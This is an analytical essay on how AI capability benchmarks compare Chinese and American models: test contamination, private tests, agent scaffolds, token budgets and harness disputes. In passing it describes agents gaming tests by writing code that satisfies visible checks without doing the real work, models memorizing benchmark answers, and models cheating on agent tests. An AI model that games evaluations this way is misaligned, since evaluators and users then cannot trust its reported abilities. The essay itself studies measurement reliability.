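The tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written solutions that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

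Scores have nevertheless kept rising. On 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4%. Vals AI, a testing company, has since archived the leaderboard because the benchmark is saturated. A score of 97% on 500 tasks means only 15 failures, so unless someone had repaired the tests, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed. It could have guessed the unstated requirements or memorized them in training. Memorization is a plausible part of the explanation, because OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen in training.

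CAISI used SWE-bench Verified in both May and July 2026, after OpenAI's statement. In its notes on the scores, CAISI warns that they tend to be lower than other evaluators' (the next section covers the reasons), but it doesn't mention contamination or the faulty tests. Keeping an old benchmark can be reasonable because it lets evaluators compare new models with older ones tested on it, but CAISI should still have told readers about the problem.

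It is unclear which models the contamination helps. If it raised every score equally, the gaps between models would stay the same. OpenAI tested only American models, so its audit shows that they had seen some of the tasks but not whether Chinese models had seen more or fewer.

### Which of CAISI's benchmarks are private

PortBench, the program-rewriting test, is the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI both built and kept private. Its score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes, so a model can get partial credit.

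Hiding the test cases from the model while it works is a separate precaution from keeping the tasks private. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a published benchmark of similar work, explains that if an agent can see the tests, it can write code that satisfies them without translating the program properly. SWE-bench Verified also hides its tests during the task, but this helps little if the model saw the solution in training.

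CAISI said in May that it planned to release an in-depth description of PortBench, but NIST's list of CAISI news in late November did not include one. CAISI has not said how many tasks PortBench has or which languages they use. If CAISI calculated the standard error for V4 Pro's score (5.4 points) in the usual way, PortBench has at most about 85 tasks.

CAISI used the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark owned by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI says "semi-private" means that a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks, though it also calls the set "uncontaminated". The foundation runs the tasks itself, so its results offer a partial check on CAISI's. Its official scores were about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, both around six points higher than CAISI's. This may be because CAISI averages the scores differently. V4 Pro had no official score at the time,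 so CAISI's score for that model, the result that matters most, could not be checked this way.

CAISI called CTF-Archive-Diamond public in its July report and did not list it among the held-out benchmarks in its May report. People sometimes describe it as private, as the Hacker News user ollin did when commenting on CAISI's results in enraged_camel's thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. Its puzzles come from a hacking-practice site developed by Arizona State University. V4 Pro did badly on this benchmark too, so secret questions cannot fully explain the model's weak results.

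### The gap on private and public tests

A 2026 analysis measured how long open models took to catch up with closed ones on eight private benchmarks and on nine public ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing the same. For example, the delay was about 4.3 months where the first closed model to cross was OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and the first open one was DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025. If the same two models accounted for several thresholds in one benchmark, the analysts counted the delay once.

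This gave about 110 data points. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Including only Chinese open models made little difference from mid-2024 on.

The private benchmarks in this analysis have several owners, none of them a government, so the larger gap on private tests does not depend on CAISI's work or on American officials' choice of questions.

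The analysts pointed out several weaknesses in their data, and most of them would make the gap look too large:

- People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host open models, choosing ones that promise not to keep the questions. Faults in the hosting can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the Chinese models itself.
- Some of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC tasks had passed through closed developers' services. If this raised closed models' scores, they would have crossed the thresholds too early.
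- The first model to cross a threshold has often been a little lucky. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances.
- Few benchmarks had tested every important model, so someone had to judge whether each recorded "first" was believable. Claude Opus 4.7, itself a closed model, made these judgements. The analysts overruled some of them, always to let a data point in.

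The hosting and exposure problems mainly affect private benchmarks, so they could explain part of the difference between public and private benchmarks. Developers also reported some of the older scores themselves. The analysts published their data and code, so others can redo the calculation with stricter rules.

The private and public benchmarks also test different things. The public group includes older exams such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The private group includes FrontierMath and both ARC benchmarks, which were designed to be hard or unfamiliar. Open models had the longest delays in the category the analysts called reasoning, where all three benchmarks were private. Open models may be further behind on hard, unfamiliar problems whether or not the questions are secret.

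### Overfitting or an unfair test

In the Hacker News thread, ollin gave two interpretations of CAISI's results. The first, which ollin favoured, was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model was less generally intelligent than GPT-5.5 on unseen tasks. The second, "less-charitable" interpretation was that the US government had found American models best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

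CAISI's two software benchmarks allow a rough test of the overfitting explanation, since one is public and the other private. The scores below come from its July report, except those of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, which are from May.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
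| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |

The two Chinese models do much worse on PortBench, the private test, as overfitting would predict. But GPT-5.4 mini, which is American and closed, does about as badly. It scores almost the same as V4 Pro on the public benchmark, so if overfitting had raised V4 Pro's public score more, V4 Pro should score lower than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench. Instead it scores slightly higher, by less than the margin of error. Opus 4.8 also drops, by 26 points, going from six points ahead of GPT-5.5 to 17 behind.

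The simplest explanation for most of this pattern is that PortBench is a harder test of a different skill and separates the strongest models from the rest. All of these models may still have some overfitting, but the scores don't show that the Chinese models have more of it.

The complaint about secrecy also has a basis. Agent tests are complicated to run, and a fault in the setup can lower one model's score by many points without affecting another's. Evaluators are more likely to notice such a fault in a model they know well, because they know roughly what it should score. If the benchmark were public, other people would eventually run the same test and get a different result, but only the evaluators can run PortBench.

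CAISI does look for some kinds of fault. Its research blog describes how models can cheat on agent tests and what CAISI learned from using AI tools to analyse records of test runs. But outsiders have no PortBench records to examine, so they cannot tell how well this worked.

Even so, the complaint applies to only a small part of the overall gap. Without PortBench, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 6.6 points in the five-field average, down from 7.7. Leaving out SWE-bench Verified instead, because of its known flaws, widens the gap to 8.8. Leaving out both benchmarks, and with them the whole software field, still leaves a gap of about seven points.

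Outsiders also cannot check the results of a developer's private tests. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it reported a 50% improvement over GLM-5.2 on its internal Z.ai Code Bench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also had an interest in a good result because it was selling the model it tested.

### How outsiders could check private tests

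An independent auditor could examine PortBench under a confidentiality agreement, without making it public. The auditor would read the tasks, the scoring code and the full records of the runs, and look for failures that came from the setup rather than the model. Alternatively, software could let outsiders analyze the data without seeing it. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such software, but has not announced any plan to give outsiders this kind of access to PortBench.

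CAISI could also publish the tasks once it stops using them. This would work especially well for open-weight models. Anyone who has kept the original V4 Pro weights could repeat the test years later, and publishing the tasks could not contaminate a model that had already finished training. Repeating the test on the American models would be harder, because developers withdraw old closed models. CAISI would also need a replacement benchmark, since later models could train on the published tasks.

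Private tests from several countries would address suspicions of national bias more directly. Ollin would not be surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation reached the opposite conclusion to CAISI's. If each country's private tests favoured its own models, that would suggest the choice of tasks or familiarity with the models was affecting the results. If Chinese, European and American institutes all wrote their own tests and found a similar gap, a hidden fault in one institute's tests would no longer be a good explanation.

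Governments have taken only small steps in this direction. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed that two institutes can work on one evaluation, but the two countries are close allies, and the institutes based their overall estimate on ExploitBench, which is public. CAISI also founded an international network of government bodies in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of practices for automated evaluations that the network's members agree on. Shared practices make results easier to compare, but outsiders still cannot see the questions.

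Researchers outside government could test some of this by running V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on *RepoMod-Bench*, which has 21 real software projects in eight programming languages. A gap similar to the one on PortBench would make a fault in CAISI's private test less likely, although the models may have seen the projects in training.

To test for overfitting, researchers need public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. ARC-AGI-2 has both a public set and a semi-private set. If Chinese models' scores fell more than American models' scores from the public set to the semi-private set, that would be much stronger evidence of overfitting than a comparison of two different benchmarks.

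## Common or model-specific prompts and agent scaffolds

Three of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's May evaluation had the models work as agents: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and SWE-bench Verified. They accounted for 4.9 of the 7.7 points by which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 in the five-field average. CAISI ran every model in the same scaffold, so part of that gap could reflect how well the scaffold suited each model.

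### How the ReAct agent works

The scaffold was the ReAct agent (short for "reasoning and acting") from Inspect, which AISI developed. AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the manual page for it, describes a simple loop:

1. The agent sends the model the task, a short general prompt and a list of tools, such as a command line and a text editor. The default prompt tells the model to reason before acting and to describe which tools it will use.
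2. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, for example a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. The software runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the conversation so far and makes its next call.
5. If the model replies without calling a tool, the agent sends a standard message telling it to continue or to submit its answer.
6. The run ends when the model calls a special "submit" tool or reaches a limit. By default it gets one submission.

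Step 5 matters because models sometimes say they are about to use a tool and then don't use it. Some other versions of ReAct end the run when this happens, so a model that tends to do this would fail tasks there that it could finish in Inspect.

Long tasks can also exceed the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When the conversation reaches that limit, Inspect's agent stops by default, but evaluators can instead have it delete old messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (one form of *compaction*). In its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI names the agent and the token budgets, but not the tools or how it handled long conversations.

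The coding tools people use at work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, are more elaborate. Developers adjust these tools to suit particular models and train models to work in them. A model can therefore do worse in an unfamiliar scaffold for reasons largely unrelated to its skill at the task.

The scaffold can also change how a model finds its answers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared Opus 4.6 in two scaffolds on *CORE-Bench*, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. In Claude Code, the model took 41% of its answers from the text that the original code printed and 3% from looking at a chart. In CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for research, the figures were 21% and 31%.

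AISI recommends ReAct as the baseline for judging more complex agents, and warns that it can be "surprisingly difficult" to beat by hand-tuning across a diverse set of tasks. That is a good reason to use it as a common scaffold. Several studies from 2026 have measured what happens when researchers replace it.

### How much scaffolds change scores

The study closest to CAISI's set-up is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which also used Inspect and its ReAct agent. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran five American models on 139 of its questions, with three attempts at each, and published the hypotheses and plan beforehand. The study compared the ReAct agent with two other scaffolds. In one, the model alternated between planning, acting and rating the work. In the other, it wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

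On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between its best scaffold and its worst, which was ReAct. GPT-5.5's varied by only 6 points. The planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini, so a comparison using only ReAct would have made Anthropic's models look weaker against GPT-5.5. Starace had expected the most capable models to depend least on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

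The 28-point difference probably overstates the effect of the loop itself. The ReAct agent had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool, so part of the difference may come from the tools. It also excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the difference to 14 points. Starace switched off extended reasoning for all the models, whereas CAISI ran V4 Pro with it set to the maximum.

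SWE-bench's public leaderboard provides rougher but broader evidence, since each entry pairs a model with a scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that a single model's scores in different scaffolds spanned a median of 15.6 percentage points, while different models' scores in a single scaffold spanned 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks.

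These entries came from many teams at different times, so they are not a controlled experiment. When a team resubmitted the same model in the same scaffold, the results typically spanned 5.4 points, and 23 in one case. Scaffolds also change between versions, even under the same name.

A scaffold that lowers every model's score by the same amount does not distort a comparison. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result from a test on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Replacing ordinary tool calls with a ReAct strategy lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 73% to 53% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 67% to 47%, so the gap between them stayed the same. A third strategy, which added worked examples to the prompt, tripled the gap. But the test had only 15 tasks, and the gap under ReAct was a single task.

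Changing the scaffold seems to affect the ranking of models more on some benchmarks than on others. Hardy and colleagues measured how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for the hard version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing, although the second estimate is very uncertain (range almost 0 to 0.58). Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the order of the models stayed stable. CAISI gives no such figure for PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond, so readers cannot tell how much the scaffold affects the rankings on those benchmarks.

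The scaffold may affect results even when scores are equal. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation ran every model in the same deliberately plain harness to make the comparison fair and the models' weaknesses easy to see. CAISI has not used ARC-AGI-3 in its comparisons.

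In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that this harness was far from neutral. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long, and its products work the same way. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

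OpenAI's explanation is specific, and ARC Prize's later results support it, though OpenAI wants customers to use the interface that has these features and chose which settings to test. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize at first replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It later tested GPT-6 Astra with both its standard harness and a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

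The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also scored higher in November with the adapted set-up (100%) than with the standard one (70.3%), according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Other companies' models can gain as much. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, ran Anthropic's Opus 5 in its own harness and got 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

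| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Adapted harness | Who ran the adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | ARC Prize |

Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score can produce almost any ranking from this table. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, well below Opus 5's. With OpenAI's settings, it scored higher than Opus 5's official result, although on a different set of games. Opus 5 then moved far ahead again with Strands Agents' harness.

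The same prompt can also put some models at a disadvantage. While testing Opus 4.8, ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models responded to its common system prompt with only an action, such as "ACTION1", while other models wrote out their reasoning in their replies. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization changed the prompt because these short replies limited what the test could reveal about the GPT and Gemini models.

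CAISI seems to have avoided the main fault OpenAI found, at least for the Chinese models. It followed the developers' recommendations on preserving internal reasoning when it ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It does not list the equivalent settings for the American models.

### Two effects in CAISI's own results

Prompts affect scores even on tests that don't use agents. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's custom prompt. The prompt asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score, but gives no mathematical advice. CAISI doesn't say why it helped. The model may have reasoned better, or the format may have made its answers easier for the scoring software to recognize, in which case the lower scores were partly a marking error.

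CAISI also doesn't say whether the other models received the prompt. At least two of them probably did not. GPT-5.5's and V4 Pro's July results on all three mathematics sets match the rounded figures in the May report, which came out before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so CAISI probably reused its earlier results for those models.

If so, the prompt affected the ranking in mathematics. GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on the three sets, just above Opus 4.8 (96.7%). Without the prompt it would have averaged roughly 87–92% and come last of the five models in the table, if the 5–10% applies to GLM-5.2. In a simple average of the report's four fields, the prompt added a modest one to two and a half points to the Chinese model's score.

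The other effect explains CAISI's low scores on SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI says are "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences". It doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

The scaffold alone could explain a large difference in scores. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The model's scores with nine different scaffolds on the public leaderboard covered almost the same range.

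Small differences in CAISI's figures therefore need caution. In its December 2025 report, CAISI scored GPT-5 at 63.0% and Opus 4 at 66.7%. A change of scaffold can easily produce a gap of 3.7 points, so the result shows that Opus 4 did better in CAISI's set-up, not that it was better at programming in general. Comparing CAISI's score for one model with a developer's own score for another would be a worse mistake. V4 Pro scored 74% in CAISI's spring test, while the August version scored 96.4% on Vals AI's leaderboard. Some of that difference comes from improvements to the model and some from the set-up, but the two scores alone cannot show how much comes from each.

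### Brand's case for preferred scaffolds

Florian Brand argues from problems like these that a real comparison of the best open and closed models would use each model's preferred harness and prompts written for that model. In the Interconnects article on CAISI's evaluation, Brand and Lambert describe the set-ups behind both CAISI's score and Epoch AI's index as standardized and simple. For coding tasks, the model gets a command line, a loop and a fixed budget of tokens, instead of the kind of tool developers train their models in, such as Claude Code or OpenCode.

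Brand's example is program translation, the skill that PortBench tests. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had already moved it from the language Zig to Rust, with a million lines of changes, even though some benchmark results imply that models cannot yet move an application to another programming language. The example shows that tests in a simple set-up can miss what people achieve with better tools. It is a weaker criticism of CAISI, because GPT-5.5 passed 78% of PortBench's hidden tests in the simple set-up. It also doesn't show whether V4 Pro would gain more from better tools than Opus 4.6 would.

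If a better scaffold helped V4 Pro and did nothing for Opus 4.6, V4 Pro would need about 19 more points on each of the three agent benchmarks to match Opus 4.6 in the five-field average. Scaffold effects of that size do occur, but one model is unlikely to get all of the benefit. To match GPT-5.5, V4 Pro would need about 50 more points on each benchmark, which is impossible on SWE-bench Verified because it already scores 74% there. The scaffold could plausibly explain part of V4 Pro's deficit, but not all of its gap to GPT-5.5, the strongest American model.

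Better elicitation could even widen the gap. In Starace's experiment, Opus 4.7 gained the most on the harder questions from switching away from ReAct. It is the successor to the model that CAISI compared with V4 Pro. Starace tested no Chinese models, so there is no comparable figure for them.

The criticism of simple scaffolds implies only that the measured gap could be wrong. It is therefore also compatible with Nathan Lambert's opposite view that the closed models are further ahead than the benchmarks suggest.

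### Why evaluators keep a common set-up

A common scaffold has practical advantages that Brand's proposal would give up. Inspect is open-source, so anyone can run the same agent on CAISI's public benchmarks and check the results. Commercial coding tools change often and may work differently a month later. If two models run in different tools, readers also cannot tell how much of the gap in their scores comes from the tools.

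The most serious difficulty is unequal effort, because tuning a scaffold takes skilled work and whichever model gets more of it will tend to look better. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI can complete, and did less for the rest. If an American government office tuned each model separately, people would suspect it of working harder on the American ones. Even if its engineers tried to be fair, they would probably know those models better.

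The scaffold that best suits a model is also not always obvious. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.3 all came from runs inside Claude Code. The natural scaffold for this Chinese model may therefore be a product of Anthropic, an American company whose models it competes with. If so, testing GLM-5.3 and an Anthropic model in Claude Code would give them a common scaffold that apparently suits both.

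These are good reasons to include a common set-up in every comparison, but they don't make it neutral. Somebody has to choose the tools, the wording of the prompt and how to handle old messages, and each choice can favour models whose developers happened to train them with a similar set-up. An evaluator who gives every model the same scaffold may therefore have measured how well each one fits that scaffold.

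As a partial compromise, CAISI kept the ReAct loop and token budgets the same but ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 at their developers' recommended settings, including those that control how randomly a model picks its words. This prevents obvious mistakes, such as running a model at a setting its developer warns against. CAISI's use of recommended settings does not extend to the tools, the wording of the agent's instructions or the handling of long conversations, which matter most on agent tasks.

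For ExploitBench, CAISI adapted the ReAct agent to closely match the benchmark's official version. This makes CAISI's results easier to compare with other people's, but it fits the scaffold to the benchmark rather than to any of the models.

ARC Prize has adopted a more informative compromise and now reports clearly labeled results from both harnesses. The standard score compares models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted score shows what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. This costs more, but CAISI would not have to repeat its whole suite. Running V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on the three agent benchmarks in one additional scaffold would directly test Brand's criticism.

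AISI warned that it had done no specific elicitation and so had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. It published no measurement to support "slightly", and the studies of scaffolds show that the effect can be large. It also did not say how much tuning the closed models had received. If they had none either, their scores may also be too low, and the true gap could be smaller or larger than the one AISI reported.

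The uncertainty is greatest in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, because the attack takes so many steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI says that such a result cannot show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the long task. Better handling of old messages might help with the second problem.

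## Token budgets, reasoning effort and repeated attempts

The order of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 in AISI's simulated attack on a company network depends on how many tokens the evaluators allow. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in the comparison, so it would have come first if AISI had stopped the test early. But it stalled at step 11, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens.

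### Why scores rise with the budget

An agent uses tokens to plan and carry out a task, check its work and recover from mistakes. With a larger budget, it can try another approach after the first one fails. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) describes two ways to use the extra tokens. The agent can make one long attempt, which lets it build on what it has already found, or several shorter ones, which raise the chance that at least one will succeed.

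Longer tasks also need more tokens. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent may fail one of them only because it ran out of tokens.

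METR (2026) considers a score at one fixed budget good enough if a larger budget would hardly change it, and less useful if the score is still rising. In a study for AISI, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, and found that benchmarks differ widely in how early scores level off.

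| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

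The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits were already generous. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because the test used only 12 problems. HealthBench is the clearest example of a test where a low limit barely lowers scores.

For hacking tasks, by contrast, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

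The token budget affects estimates of progress as well as single scores. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder reports that the time horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days at the lower budget and every 40 to 50 days at the higher one.

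AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap on purpose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that a constant cap makes results comparable over time, and that without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. However, the cap also makes the scores understate what models can do.

A low token cap makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are if they use extra tokens less well than the leading closed models. AISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at 2.5 million tokens, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks at 100 million. However, these are also different kinds of task, and AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

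### How CAISI and AISI count tokens

An agent re-reads the conversation on every turn, so most of the tokens it processes in a long run are text it has already seen. Developers can cache this text and charge much less for it, so evaluators have to decide how much it should count toward the token budget.

CAISI gives it a small weight. In its CAISI report on GLM-5.2, it defines its budget unit as follows:

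weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is everything the model writes. Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the model reads it. CAISI allows 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose an agent takes 40 turns. On each turn it reads an average of 50,000 tokens of context and writes 1,000 tokens. Over the whole run, 60,000 of the tokens it reads are unique.

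| | Tokens | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 40,000 | 100% | 40,000 |
| Unique input | 60,000 | 23% | 13,800 |
| Total input | 2,000,000 | 2% | 40,000 |
| Whole run | 2,040,000 | | 93,800 |

The raw total is 2.04 million tokens, because the total input already includes the unique input. The weighted total is about 94,000.

AISI counts raw tokens. McFadyen and colleagues state that its limits of 50 million tokens on hacking tasks and 100 million on the simulated network cover input, output and reasoning. If the 2.5-million limit works the same way, the agent in the example would use more than four-fifths of it, but less than a tenth of CAISI's limit on PortBench. For this agent, CAISI's limit of 1 million is equivalent to about 22 million raw tokens, even though the number is smaller than AISI's 2.5 million.

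The ratio between the raw and weighted totals is not fixed. If the agent wrote 5,000 tokens per turn instead of 1,000, and the software discarded the extra reasoning before the next turn, the raw total would rise by 8%, to 2.2 million, but the weighted total would almost triple, to about 254,000. CAISI's cap is therefore more restrictive for models that reason at length, while AISI's is more restrictive for models that take many turns or carry a long context.

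CAISI's weights count the first reading of a token as 25% of an output token (23% plus 2%) and each later reading as 2%. At the prices in CAISI's report on V4 Pro, the equivalent figures are about 17% and 1.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 50% and 0.4% for V4 Pro. The weights, which are the same for every model, are therefore closer to OpenAI's pricing than to DeepSeek's. With a dollar budget at each developer's own prices, V4 Pro would have used less of its budget on re-reading its context and more on reading new text.

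On ExploitBench, CAISI limited models to 300 messages per task instead of limiting tokens. A message can be a short command on its own or come after pages of reasoning, so this limit favours models that get more done per message.

Equal token caps don't give two models quite the same allowance, because models split text into tokens differently. If a program is 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,000 for another, the second uses more of its allowance to read the same code.

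CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not give the share of each model's runs that ended at the token cap, which would be the most useful figure for judging how much the caps affect the scores. If V4 Pro ran out of tokens on a third of its PortBench tasks and Opus 4.6 on almost none, the gap between their scores would partly reflect how efficiently they use tokens. The cap would explain very little of that gap if neither model often reached it.

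### Results on "The Last Ones"

AISI gives each model up to 100 million tokens per run on "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated company network, and plots the number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. By July, no model had finished the network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and that AISI expected it to go further with more. McFadyen and colleagues later measured how fast each model was improving between half the token limit and the full limit. They treated a curve as nearly flat if, at that rate, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. Three of the five models were still improving, so their results at 100 million tokens are a minimum for what they could score with more. The oldest model,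 Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one.

The curves don't show exactly what would have happened with a lower limit. METR points out that an agent told it has a small budget may use a different strategy, though it is unclear how much this matters in practice. GLM-5.2's early lead might disappear if every model were told at the start that it had a lower limit.

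| Model | Published | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

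The average number of steps and the number of complete runs measure different things. Kimi K3 completed roughly 170 steps in ten attempts. Its single complete run accounts for 32 of them, and the other nine runs averaged about 15. Its overall average was only one step higher than Opus 4.6's in April, but Opus 4.6 never completed a run.

Ten runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and a difference between six and seven successes could easily be due to chance.

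### Did the token limit hold Kimi K3 back?

A security practitioner objected that Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens and had probably hit the 100-million-token limit well before reaching its best result. The practitioner added that the limit counts re-read text, and estimated that it was equivalent to only about 5 million tokens in other evaluations.

The point about counting is correct. At the ratio in the worked example, 100 million raw tokens come to about 4.6 million weighted ones. The low cost of V4 Pro's runs on the same network also suggests that they consisted mostly of re-reading. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens cost $1.19. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million output tokens would have cost $348, and 100 million cached input tokens $1.45. DeepSeek had presumably cut its prices by the time of AISI's estimate, but the estimate still makes sense only if nearly all the tokens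 were cached input.

It is harder to tell whether the limit affected K3's result. Long reasoning uses little of a raw token budget by itself, but it uses much more if the software keeps it in the conversation, because the model then rereads it on every later turn. UK AISI and CAISI don't say how they handled K3's reasoning or how many of its runs reached the limit.

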